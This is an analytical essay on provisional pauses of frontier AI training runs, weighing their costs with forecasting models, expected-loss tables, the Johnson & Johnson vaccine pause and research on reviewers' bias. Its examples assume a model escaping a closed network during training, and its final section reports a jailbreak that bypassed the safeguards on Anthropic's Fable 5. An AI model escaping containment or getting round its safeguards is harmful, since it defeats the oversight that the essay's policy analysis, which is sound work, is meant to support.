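In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, says the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model behaves as people intend. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate American developers from one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

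Anthropic's six-week delay affected only one training run, and its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that when the AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two or three days later, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is presumably small because the company keeps finding better methods during the delay and uses them when the run starts.

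The same model gives much longer delays for the waiting periods that Amodei proposed:

| What stops | Length | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of each new model for AI research | 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Use of each new model for AI research | 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

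Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the effect of a wait after every AI improvement. A 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The delays are not longer because research continues during each wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

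An order's scope can therefore matter more than its length. A pause on one pretraining run may barely slow the developer, while an order that also stopped its staff from using AI in their research would slow it much more. Lifland wants a far longer slowdown, and a low estimate for six weeks helps his case that Anthropic has done too little. The general point still seems sound, because a company can make progress without its largest run.

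The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on the day Amodei announced the delay is poor evidence that the delay cost little. Tech Trenches points out that the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it. Anthropic's October listing documents had also disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

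The company's own account suggests the opposite. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to keep to its mission. In an earlier post quoted by Tech Trenches, he said that holding back one model, Mythos, from February to June had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a several-month lead. He has an interest in making these sacrifices look large, and outsiders cannot check them, but a four-month delay could easily matter even though a six-week delay did not.

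Anthropic's delay was voluntary and did not bind its rivals. The company chose the date, had time to plan and could find other work for its chips. An imposed pause might start without warning in the middle of a training run, which would make each week more expensive. The cost of Anthropic's six-week delay is therefore only a rough guide to the cost of a three-week imposed pause.

### Benefits that arrive later

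A pause may also delay useful technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even a short delay could be fatal for people who would otherwise have lived to receive a cure.

Nick Bostrom takes this idea much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper that mainly considers the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive today will die without much better medicine. In a simple version of his calculation, people have 40 years left on average but would have 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing. Building it would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%,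 because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's fuller models let safety improve over time, so waiting can be worthwhile. Under many sets of assumptions, the best plan is to move quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. His paper therefore counts against long delays, but not against a short pause late in development.

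The size of this loss depends on how many people a miss would kill. About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would prevent nearly all deaths, a pause that delayed it by three weeks would lead to about 3.6 million more deaths. If a miss, set at 1,000 units, would kill all 8 billion people, the loss from the delay is only 0.45 units. But if a miss would kill 10 million people, the loss is about 360 units, and no pause would be worthwhile.

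These figures assume that pausing one run holds back the whole field for three weeks, which is very unlikely. If it held the field back for one day, the losses would be 0.02 and 17 units, and lower still after allowing for the chance that superintelligence arrives late anyway or never ends ageing. The loss is proportional to the delay in the benefits, which may be much shorter than the pause. An oversight body also has to measure c and L in the same terms. It would be a mistake to count every benefit that AI might bring as a loss from the pause while counting only a modest accident as the loss from a miss.

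### Danger that continues during a pause

A pause may leave some of the danger in place. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that separates two sources of it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows development from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The chance of catastrophe at any moment depends on three things:

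danger = (danger from models in use + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

The danger from models already in use builds up every month, even if progress has stopped. Each step to a stronger model adds further danger, because nobody yet knows the new model's properties. A pause in progress removes the danger from new models but not the danger from those in use. Safety research can continue during the pause, and it lowers both.

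Computing capacity also keeps growing, doubling every six months in the model. Because of diminishing returns, research speed doubles only once a year. A developer that resumes after a pause therefore works faster than before and recovers some of the lost time. By Gan's equations, a three-week pause at the start delays the end of the period by about a week. The same pause delays it by about two weeks if it comes after twelve months, and by almost three weeks if it comes near the end. This assumes that the developer keeps installing chips during the pause and can use all of them afterwards.

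The danger from models in use also depends on timing. At the start these models are fairly weak, and three weeks of using them carries about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same mathematical model, puts the hazard rate at the end at 2.82 a month if nobody has done any safety research. Eighteen months of safety research reduce it to about 0.6 a month, which adds up to about 0.4 over three weeks. Even after that research, a three-week pause at the end that let everyone keep using the strongest models would carry a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.4), or roughly one in three.

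That last result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The model sets the total chance of catastrophe at 75% and puts three-quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months. It also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, so finishing sooner reduces exposure. If powerful models stayed dangerous afterwards, finishing sooner would not avoid the danger. Even so, the result suggests that restricting use as well as training matters most late in development, when Bostrom often favours a pause.

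All of the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says they describe a scenario and are not estimates. Surveys that Gan cites found that AI researchers typically put the risk at 5% to 10%, but the model needs a risk of at least about 12% to reproduce the racing behaviour that Gan wants to explain. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which losses a pause leaves untouched than for estimating their size.

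### Ground lost to rivals

Companies in a race care most about their position. In Gan's model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and each month's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If the laboratories are otherwise equal, a three-week delay reduces one laboratory's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 32.2%, and a six-week delay reduces it to about 31.1%. The loss is small and grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

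The cost of a pause would be much larger if the first developer to finish took the whole market. Three weeks could then lose a developer that market in a close race, though they would change nothing in a race with a six-month gap. Gan did not measure how much a head start matters. The model uses the value that makes three racing laboratories spend half their computing capacity on research, so it provides little evidence that a short delay would matter as little in real markets.

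Rivals gain most of what a paused developer loses. This shift harms society only if the rivals are more dangerous or the pause makes everyone race harder. A body assessing public harm should not count a lost contract in full when a similar company wins it. But pausing the most careful developer for three weeks could increase the danger if a careless one took the lead.

Foreign rivals are a greater worry because a national body cannot order them to stop. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower country six months behind the leader. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap narrows. It therefore needs twelve months, not six, to catch up with a leader that has stopped completely. A three-week pause is only about 6% of that time.

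The twelve months are an input to the model, again taken from the AI Futures Project. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to close the gap, and three weeks would be about a sixth of that. A single short pause still looks acceptable, but several in a row might not. Long pauses are riskier still because computing capacity keeps growing. After a two-year pause, the follower could close the same gap in 5.7 months.

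### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

Lost trust is harder to quantify. The best-known short pause on early evidence of danger began on 13 April 2021, when two American health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. More than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine by then. Six women aged between 18 and 48 had developed a rare and serious kind of blood clot, and one of them had died.

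The agencies spent ten days looking for more cases and telling doctors how to recognise and treat the clots. By 23 April they had found 15 cases among about 8 million vaccinated people. All 15 were women, and three had died. The rate among women under 50 was about seven in a million. The agencies decided that the vaccine's benefits outweighed this risk, lifted the pause and added a warning.

The review confirmed that the clots were a real problem, but the danger was too small to justify keeping the vaccine off the market. A review of a training run could also find a real fault but a modest L. The body would then need a response between a definitive halt and letting the run continue, such as a warning or a restriction on use.

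In polls by YouGov for The Economist, the share of Americans who thought the vaccine was safe dropped from 52% to 37% within days. Later in April KFF, a health research organisation, found that 46% of adults were confident that it was safe, compared with 69% each for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Confidence seems to have fallen mostly in the paused vaccine and much less in the others.

It is harder to tell whether the pause reduced uptake. Americans received about 8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in the six weeks before the pause, but fewer than 5 million in the eleven weeks after it. Contamination at a Baltimore factory had also cut the supply, and the other vaccines were by then easy to get. Vaccinations of all kinds peaked in mid-April and then declined. Some commentators blamed the pause, but many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had their first dose,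 so demand would probably have fallen anyway.

Confidence in the vaccine fell when the pause was announced and stayed low after the ten days ended. A five-day pause would probably have harmed the vaccine's reputation nearly as much. If customers react to a paused AI model in the same way, c includes a fixed amount, incurred when the pause is announced, that a shorter review cannot reduce. The body could keep the order confidential until the review ends, but the secrecy would look like a cover-up if the order leaked, and outsiders would find it harder to check whether the body was acting fairly.

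The comparison with AI is loose in one respect, because the vaccine campaign depended on millions of people choosing to have an injection, while a developer has to obey a pause whether or not it trusts the body that orders it. The body still needs staff to report problems, developers to cooperate with reviewers and legislators to keep funding it. At p = 5%, nineteen of every twenty pauses would stop a harmless run. One false alarm might do little damage to the body's standing, but twenty could do a lot, and whoever orders the next pause may not consider how that damage affects later decisions. But the body would also lose trust if it missed a dangerous run.

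### The example with a more expensive pause

The case for a pause survives a fairly large increase in c, but the range of probabilities in which it is the best choice narrows from both sides. Keeping the other figures in the example the same gives these ranges, if a review requires a pause:

| Loss from the pause itself (c) | Range of p in which a pause is best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% to 47% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 45% |
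| 20 | 3.3% to 37% |
| 40 | 5.5% to 26% |
| 60 | 7.7% to 16% |
| Above about 73 | None |

At c = 40 and p = 5%, pausing has an expected loss of 54.5 units, compared with 50 for letting the run continue, so the body should not pause. At p = 20%, pausing is the best choice, with an expected loss of 68 units, compared with 80 for a definitive halt and 200 for continuing. Pausing becomes better than continuing at p = 5.5%, which is still below the 9.1% at which the body should order a definitive halt if it has no other way to stop the run. But this gap is much smaller than the one between 1.6% and 9.1%.

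A three-week pause is sometimes worthwhile unless it does nearly three-quarters as much damage as a definitive halt. Idle chips and restarts do far less damage than that. Falling behind rivals might do that much if the race is very close, and so might a collapse of trust if developers stopped cooperating with the body.

A high c weakens the case for a pause more when reviewers can work while training continues, because the pause must then prevent enough harm during the review to outweigh its own loss. At c = 40, a pause is never the best choice if less than about 17% of the loss L would occur before the review ended. If half of L would occur by then, a pause is best when the probability of danger is between 8.9% and 26%. It therefore needs almost as much evidence as a definitive halt would if that were the only way to stop the run. When c is high, the body should usually begin with a review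 alone unless it fears an immediate harm such as an escape.

These ranges also affect how long the body should make the pause. If most of c comes at the start, a slightly longer pause that lets reviewers finish a better test may be worthwhile. Suppose the pause causes 30 units of loss at the start and 1 unit a week after that. Extending it from three weeks to five adds 2 units. If the extra time raises the share of dangerous runs that the review catches from 0.8 to 0.9, it removes 5 units of expected loss at p = 5%, so the longer pause is better. A body that wants every pause to be as short as possible could easily choose three weeks instead.

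### Safety work and rules for every developer

Supporters can reply that a pause does some good even when the run is harmless, because safety researchers gain time. In Gan's model, a twelve-month pause at the start reduces all later danger by about 64% and lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But Gan chose the speed of safety research to produce that 40%, so the result is an assumption about how useful safety research is. At the same speed, a three-week pause would reduce later danger by about 6% at most. Growth in computing capacity would reduce the gain, because the developer would recover some of the lost time.

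This gain is small for the paused run itself. At p = 5%, after a review that catches nine in ten dangerous runs, the remaining danger has an expected loss of 5 units, and a 6% reduction lowers that by only 0.3 units. To offset the 5 units lost to the pause, the extra safety work would also have to make later models safer. That is plausible, since a better test for escapes can protect many models, but researchers would have made some of that progress without a pause. If the developer's safety staff spend the three weeks answering reviewers' questions, they may do no extra safety work. In Gan's model, a delay without any safety learning only prolongs exposure to the models already in use.

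The other reply is to stop every developer at once, so that none gains ground. Gan's figures suggest that this matters a great deal for lasting restraint. If one of three laboratories slows almost to a standstill, the others reduce the share of their computing capacity spent on research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If a common rule imposes the same slow pace on all three, the chance falls to 6%. The single laboratory therefore achieves only about 27% of the common rule's reduction in risk. These figures apply only loosely to a three-week pause for one suspicious model, which has a different purpose and can succeed without slowing anyone else.

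A common pause also multiplies the direct losses. Suppose c is 40 units, of which 5 come from idle chips and disruption and 35 from ground lost to rivals. Pausing all three developers removes the 35 but triples the 5, for a total of 15. A pause would then be best between 2.7% and 39%. If the ground lost to rivals were only 5 units, pausing one developer would cause a loss of 10, while pausing all three would still cause 15. With three developers, a common pause causes a smaller total loss than pausing one only if the ground lost to rivals is more than twice the direct loss to each developer.

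A short pause also stops developers whose models have shown no sign of danger. Alaga and Schuett accept this because other developers may be building similar models. The case for stopping them is fairly strong if the test revealed a problem with a method they all use, but weak if the problem was a fault in one company's security. The body could ask less of the other developers, such as delaying the release of similar models until the review ends.

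No rule of this kind currently exists. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and does not limit speed, so in the model each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as before. A binding national rule would protect a paused developer only from its domestic rivals. In Gan's model with a foreign follower, some national rules reduce the leader's own risk but raise the risk to the world, because they slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up. Those rules last much longer than three weeks, but a body that repeatedly paused every domestic developer could have the same effect.

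## Whether reviewers lift the pauses they imposed

The fourth premise is that the oversight body will lift the pause if the alarm proves false. In the base case, reviewers wrongly keep one in ten harmless runs stopped, because even good tests sometimes give wrong results. But the reviewers may be the same people who ordered the pause three weeks earlier, and they could have reasons besides a wrong test result to keep the run stopped.

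Suppose the body puts the probability of danger at 20% after a model escapes from a closed network, and a second team then finds no escapes. The reviewers may stay too close to 20% because they started there (anchoring). They may search the new records for hints of an escape and explain away the clean results (confirmation bias). They may want to show that they were right to order the pause. Or they may think the run is harmless but fear blame if they release it and turn out to be wrong. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a new panel has no earlier decision to defend, but people can blame it just as easily.

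### How much the first alarm should still count

Reluctance to lift a pause can be reasonable rather than biased, because the first test result is still evidence after the second one comes in. A body that ignored the first result would let too many dangerous runs resume.

Whether the body should lift a pause depends on how clear the review's result is and on how high p was beforehand. In the base case, a review that clears the run lowers p from 5% to 0.6%. A vaguer result, only twice as common in harmless runs as in dangerous ones, lowers it to 2.6%, and the body should still lift the pause. But if p was 20% before the review, the same vague result lowers it only to 11%. That is still above the 9.1% threshold for a definitive halt, so the body would be right not to release the run, though the developer would probably call this stubborn.

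The mistake is to count the alarm twice, since the 5% already includes the first test result. Suppose that result was five times as common in dangerous runs as in harmless ones, and the reviewers multiply the odds by five again because the original escape still worries them. After a vague review, they will put p at 12% instead of 2.6% and keep a run stopped that they should release. They will still lift the pause after a clear review, because the error raises their estimate only from 0.6% to 2.8%. A moderate bias is therefore most harmful when the review is vague, which is another reason to choose a decisive test before the pause begins.

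### Anchoring and slanted reading

In anchoring experiments, people see a number and then make an estimate. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* describes one in which judges read about a serious injury and decided how much compensation to award. Half of them first had to rule on a claim that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, and the others awarded $1,249,000. The legal minimum was unrelated to how badly the plaintiff was hurt, yet mentioning it seems to have lowered the awards by 29%. In a German experiment, judges and prosecutors gave longer sentences for shoplifting after rolling a high number with loaded dice.

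In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), Bystranowski, Janik and Próchnicki pooled the experiments on legal decisions and concluded that irrelevant numbers influence damages and prison terms, though several factors may change the size of the effect. Anchoring has been less reliable elsewhere. In *Anchoring in Economics* (2020), Li, Maniadis and Sedikides combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something. The strong, consistent effects found in early studies became weaker and less consistent in later ones.

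A technical panel has less room for this error than a judge choosing a sum of money. If a model escapes in none of forty attempts, the first estimate of p can't change that count. But the estimate could still influence how the panel scores doubtful attempts, or how much it trusts the new test. A simple precaution is to give the reviewers the developer's estimate as well as the evaluator's. When 475 German law students read sentencing demands from both the prosecution and the defence, both demands affected the sentences they chose, and the order made no difference.

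Confirmation bias is a more serious worry because it affects how people read the evidence. In an experiment published in 2019 by the psychologist Moa Lidén and two colleagues at Uppsala University, 64 Swedish judges read eight criminal cases. In some cases they decided whether to detain the defendant before trial, and in others they were told what a colleague had decided. They then rated the evidence and gave a verdict. Judges rated the incriminating evidence as stronger when they had ordered detention themselves than when a colleague had, and they were more likely to convict. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science* reports that they were almost three times more likely to convict.

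This is the closest experiment to a pause and review. It also partly separates bias from the weight the first decision deserves, because somebody had ordered detention in both groups. However, judges who choose detention presumably found the case convincing, while some of those who read about a colleague's order would have released the defendant, so part of the gap may come from differences between judges that existed before anyone was detained. The judges also worked from short written scenarios. Engel (2022), in *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of such experiments, asks how the safeguards of court procedure affect judges' decisions. In a real review, the developer's own experts could object to a slanted reading.

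Prosecutors show a different pattern. *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019) found that Swedish prosecutors assessed suspects in a reasonably balanced way until they had decided whether to charge them, but looked more for signs of guilt after pressing charges. Students given the same task were biased against arrested suspects throughout. Experience may protect people from bias while they are deciding, but less so once they have taken a side. Prosecutors who press charges have to argue for a conviction, whereas reviewers who impose a pause need not argue for it. An oversight body could easily lose this advantage by asking its reviewers to defend the pause against the developer's appeal.

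### Commitment to an earlier order

American lawyers have debated the same problem with preliminary injunctions. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, argues that judges who must revisit an early decision will tend to stick to it, especially if it led to losses that nobody can recover. Lynch draws on psychological research about other kinds of decision and did not measure how often judges change their minds.

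Lynch's strongest example is also the reverse of a provisional pause. A judge refuses an injunction, a forest is cut down, and the judge then has a strong motive to conclude that the plaintiff's case was weak all along. In Lynch's 2023 article on public law, the bias again harms someone who was refused an injunction. The equivalent for AI would be an oversight body that lets a run continue, sees some harm follow and then plays down the evidence of danger, so even a body that never pauses anything can become locked into its earlier decisions.

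Reviewers who impose a pause may want to justify the damage it does to the developer. If the damage is small, they have little to justify and can more easily admit that the run was harmless. Admitting a mistake is much harder if the developer lost a major contract because of the pause. More harmful pauses may therefore also be less likely to end on time, which connects the fourth premise to the second.

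Leubsdorf, whose proposal was the basis for Posner's formula, was less worried. He pointed out that a judge may rule the same way twice simply because the same person is looking at the same case. He also thought that a detailed early opinion could help the losing side by showing it which of the judge's tentative views to attack at trial. Bray, by contrast, warned about judges who announce an early view. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger may depend on what the early opinion contains. A list of unanswered questions gives the developer specific points to address without committing the body to a conclusion.

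Records of real cases don't settle the matter. Fatma Marouf and colleagues studied immigrants who asked American appeals courts to let them stay while they appealed against deportation. Among those who eventually won, courts had refused almost as many of these requests as they had granted. People could therefore win after an early refusal, but different judges may have made the two decisions. The finding also doesn't show how many more people would have won without an early refusal.

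The psychologist Barry Staw measured commitment more directly in 1976. He asked 240 students to play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while the rest were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then learned how the funded division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million, compared with roughly $8 million to $9 million in the other groups. If reviewers behave this way, those who imposed a pause will be most reluctant to lift it when new evidence undermines the case for it. Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect, and how students spend imaginary money is a poor guide to how engineers read test results.

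A later study by Staw and two colleagues is more persuasive because it concerns professionals with real money at stake. It followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to write off bad loans after senior managers had left. New managers may differ from old ones in other ways, but the result fits the Swedish experiment. People seem to find it easier to abandon someone else's decision than their own.

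Unlike most of these decision-makers, an oversight body would come to lift pauses routinely, because most of the runs it pauses at p = 5% will be harmless. A reviewer who has already released a dozen runs may hardly see the next release as an admission of error. This is less likely to help in the first few years, when every pause would be unusual and make the news.

### Blame for lifting a pause

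A rational reviewer can still keep a harmless run stopped. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) protects its reputation and is especially afraid of approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous. Journalists can find that drug's victims, and legislators can invite them to a hearing. If the agency delays a good drug, people may also die, but their families usually don't know that an unapproved drug would have saved them.

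When a clear review has lowered p to 0.6%, a reviewer who cares only about blame will still lift the pause unless a miss would bring more than about 170 times as much blame as a false alarm. In the example, a miss is only ten times as harmful as a false alarm. But no one sees a stopped run turn out to be harmless, so the reviewer may expect no blame for keeping it stopped. In that case, even a tiny chance of disaster is enough reason not to lift the pause.

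This asymmetry is probably weaker for AI than for medicines. A paused developer knows what it has lost and can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had richer patient organisations and more press coverage, which suggests that regulators respond to the harm from delay when somebody draws attention to it. The people who would have benefited from a delayed AI model may go as unnoticed as patients who miss out on a delayed drug, but the developer will complain on their behalf.

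Regulators sometimes lift or relax their own pauses within weeks. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause ended after ten days, even though the clotting risk was real. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* describes a similar case. In early July 2014 the FDA stopped a trial of an experimental Ebola drug because healthy volunteers had shown signs of an immune reaction. In August, during the West African epidemic, it relaxed the order so that infected patients could receive the drug under certain conditions. In both cases people urgently wanted the product, so the harm from waiting was hard to overlook. Two well-known cases don't establish how often technical agencies reverse themselves this quickly.

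An expiry date also changes who has to take responsibility. If a pause lasts until somebody lifts it, one official has to sign the release and may be blamed for it, whereas a pause that ends automatically needs a signature only to keep the run stopped. People generally blame others less for failing to act than for acting, so reviewers should find it easier to let a pause expire than to lift it. Without an expiry date, a stop can also continue because nobody makes a decision. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* sorted 298 suspended drug trials by outcome and needed a separate category for those that nobody had explicitly ended or resumed. However, the companies running the trials had suspended them, so the study doesn't show how regulators treat their own orders.

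### The example with reluctant reviewers

In the example, all these pressures raise r, the share of harmless runs that the review keeps stopped. If r rises from 10% to 50%, the probability of danger above which a pause is worthwhile rises from 1.6% to 5.8%. With r at 50% and a 5% probability of danger, pausing has an expected loss of 57.5 units, compared with 50 for letting the run continue. At that probability, the two options are equal when r is about 42%.

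A pause that the body never lifts is a definitive halt with an extra loss of c. At p = 5%, its expected loss is 100 units, compared with 95 for ordering the halt at once, and it is better than going on only if the probability of danger is above 9.5%. If everyone knew that pauses always became permanent, weaker evidence would not justify imposing them.

Reluctant reviewers also miss fewer dangerous runs, because they keep some stopped that a fair review would clear. Suppose they refuse to release 44% of the runs that a fair review would clear, whether or not the runs are dangerous. This raises r to 0.5, but it also raises the share of dangerous runs they catch from 0.9 to 0.94. The higher catch rate reduces the expected loss at p = 5% only from 57.5 units to 55.3, because very few of the runs that a fair review clears are dangerous. With these figures, refusing to lift pauses regardless of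 the evidence reduces expected loss only if p was initially above about 47%, and at that level the body should have ordered a definitive halt immediately.

The Swedish experiment gives a very rough idea of how large the bias might be. Suppose having ordered the pause triples the odds that reviewers will keep a run stopped. The share of harmless runs wrongly kept stopped rises from 10% to 25%, and the share of dangerous runs caught rises from 90% to 96%. At p = 5%, pausing has an expected loss of 30.5 units, still well below 50, and the threshold rises from 1.6% to 3.0%. A bias as large as the one in the experiment would therefore weaken the case for a provisional pause but not defeat it, at least when the only alternative is doing nothing.

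Pausing looks less favourable when compared with a review that lets the run continue. Reviewers who have not ordered a pause have no decision to defend, so they may be less biased. If they are fair and reviewers of a paused run have the bias described above, a pause at p = 5% is better only when more than 36% of the loss L would occur before the review ended, compared with 11% when both groups are fair. Few alarms would meet the 36% threshold, apart from those about an immediate danger such as an escape during training.

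### Making it easier to lift a pause

The most direct remedy is to have the pause reviewed by people who did not order it. The Swedish experiment and the study of banks both support this. A new panel would need time to learn the case, though, and some American appeals courts deliberately send an appeal to judges who have already ruled on an emergency request in it. In the example, the extra time is worthwhile. If a new panel takes an extra week, the loss rises by about 1 unit, but removing a bias as large as the Swedish one reduces the loss by 11 units at p = 5%.

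New reviewers will still know that their colleagues were worried, and they may work for the same agency and want to protect its reputation. For some tests, the body can hide which model caused the alarm by giving the new team several saved models to review. A court can't do anything similar with a defendant. Who picks the panel also matters. Cogdill (2024) warns in *The Law of Vibes* that litigants seek out judges whose biases favour them, and both developers and their accusers would have reason to do the same. Drawing the reviewers by lot from an agreed list would make that harder.

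Naming in advance the results that would lift the pause guards against needless renewals and also leaves less room for biased interpretation of the evidence. It is one of the few remedies that help protect reviewers from blame, since they can point to a rule that everybody had accepted. But the criteria have to determine the outcome. In a second Swedish experiment, 80 law students assessed the evidence in criminal cases, and some of them rated each piece separately before judging the whole. Those students thought the total evidence was weaker than the others did, but their verdicts were no different. A checklist that leaves the final decision open may therefore change what reviewers write without changing what they decide.

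If the panel waits until a run is flagged to write the criteria for lifting the pause, it may already be biased. It could demand a hundred clean tests because it expects the model to fail one. Writing general criteria for each kind of danger before any run is flagged would avoid some of this bias. But general criteria would fit unusual cases badly, and reviewers would need a way to respond if they discovered a different danger during the review.

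If the developer had to prove that its model was safe, r could come close to 1. A legal rule could instead put the burden of proof back on whoever raised the alarm, so that the run resumes unless they meet the standard for a definitive halt. How well this works depends heavily on the standard. In the base case, a review that finds danger raises p from 5% to only 32%. If the accuser had to show that danger was more likely than not, the body would release every run the review flagged, including the dangerous ones. The pause would then achieve nothing, and its expected loss would be 55 units, worse than never pausing. A 9.1% standard would avoid this problem, but many lawyers would probably find it strange to call that proof.

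Lynch's remedy is to require less evidence at the start. A judge who has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win has taken a position on the whole case, while one who finds only "serious questions" can later decide either way without contradicting the first order. This helps the case for provisional AI pauses, because a body that pauses a run at p = 5% has openly said that the run is probably harmless and has nothing to retract if the review finds no danger.

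This argument is fairly convincing about commitment to a stated view, but less so about commitment to an action. Swedish judges can order detention on weaker evidence than they need for a conviction, yet judges in the experiment who had ordered detention were still more likely to convict. A modest order may also do little to reduce the fear of blame, since a reviewer who releases a run before a disaster will be blamed whatever the order said. And a lower standard leads to more pauses of harmless runs, so any remaining bias affects more developers.

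Two smaller measures, written reasons and quick appeals, would help to expose bias that the other measures fail to prevent. In the 2023 article, Lynch suggests that judges who explain their decisions in writing may be less affected by lock-in. Bray sees the right to appeal an injunction immediately as a safeguard against a judge's first impressions, because an early mistake can otherwise distort the rest of the case. An appeal against a three-week pause would have to be decided within days, so it could probably examine only whether the body had specific evidence and a suitable test.

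### Pressure to lift too early

Reviewers may also give in too easily. A paused developer has strong reasons to argue, lobby and threaten to sue, and it controls much of the information the reviewers need. Its government may worry more about falling behind another country than about one model. The veto in the MIRI draft treaty would let the United States or China act on that worry. The reviewers may even hope to work for the developer one day.

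Deadlines can have a similar effect. A 1992 US law led the FDA to adopt target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that approvals clustered just before these dates, and that drugs approved then were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data. A fixed expiry date protects developers from an endless pause, but if the finding is right, it may also lead reviewers to rush the last tests and let some dangerous runs through.

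The two failures can be compared in the example. The reluctant panel in this table keeps 44% of the runs that it should release, and the pressured panel releases 44% of the runs that it should keep stopped. The figures are expected losses:

| Option | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with a fair panel | 19.5 | 33 |
| Pause with a reluctant panel | 55.3 | 56.1 |
| Pause with a pressured panel | 35.3 | 109.4 |
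| Going on | 50 | 200 |
| Definitive halt | 95 | 80 |

At p = 5%, reviewers' reluctance to lift the pause does more damage than giving in to pressure, and makes pausing worse than letting the run continue. At p = 20%, giving in does more damage, and the body would do better to order a definitive halt at once than to rely on reviewers who can't resist the developer. The usual objection, that officials never give up their powers, is therefore most serious for pauses based on weak evidence. When the evidence is stronger, supporters of a pause have more reason to fear that it will end too soon.

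Some protections against reviewers' reluctance to lift a pause make it easier for developers to apply pressure. If a pause expires automatically, a developer whose model is dangerous may gain by handing over records slowly until the time runs out. The body could suspend the countdown whenever the developer misses a deadline for records. But reviewers who didn't want to lift the pause could then keep asking for more records, so somebody outside the panel would have to decide whether each request was reasonable.

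## Two halts of 2026 that began on incomplete evidence

Two halts in the summer of 2026 tested some of these premises. In June the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models after hearing that someone had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. In August OpenAI paused part of its work on its Astra model because early tests suggested that the model might be exceptionally good at hacking.

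Neither halt was a true provisional pause. The June order stopped people from using finished models but did not restrict training, and it had no expiry date. OpenAI imposed its pause on itself, and neither halt was international. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often halts on early evidence are mistaken.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who says the government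 had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic and that the government learned of it almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it was probably not exaggerating to hurt a rival.

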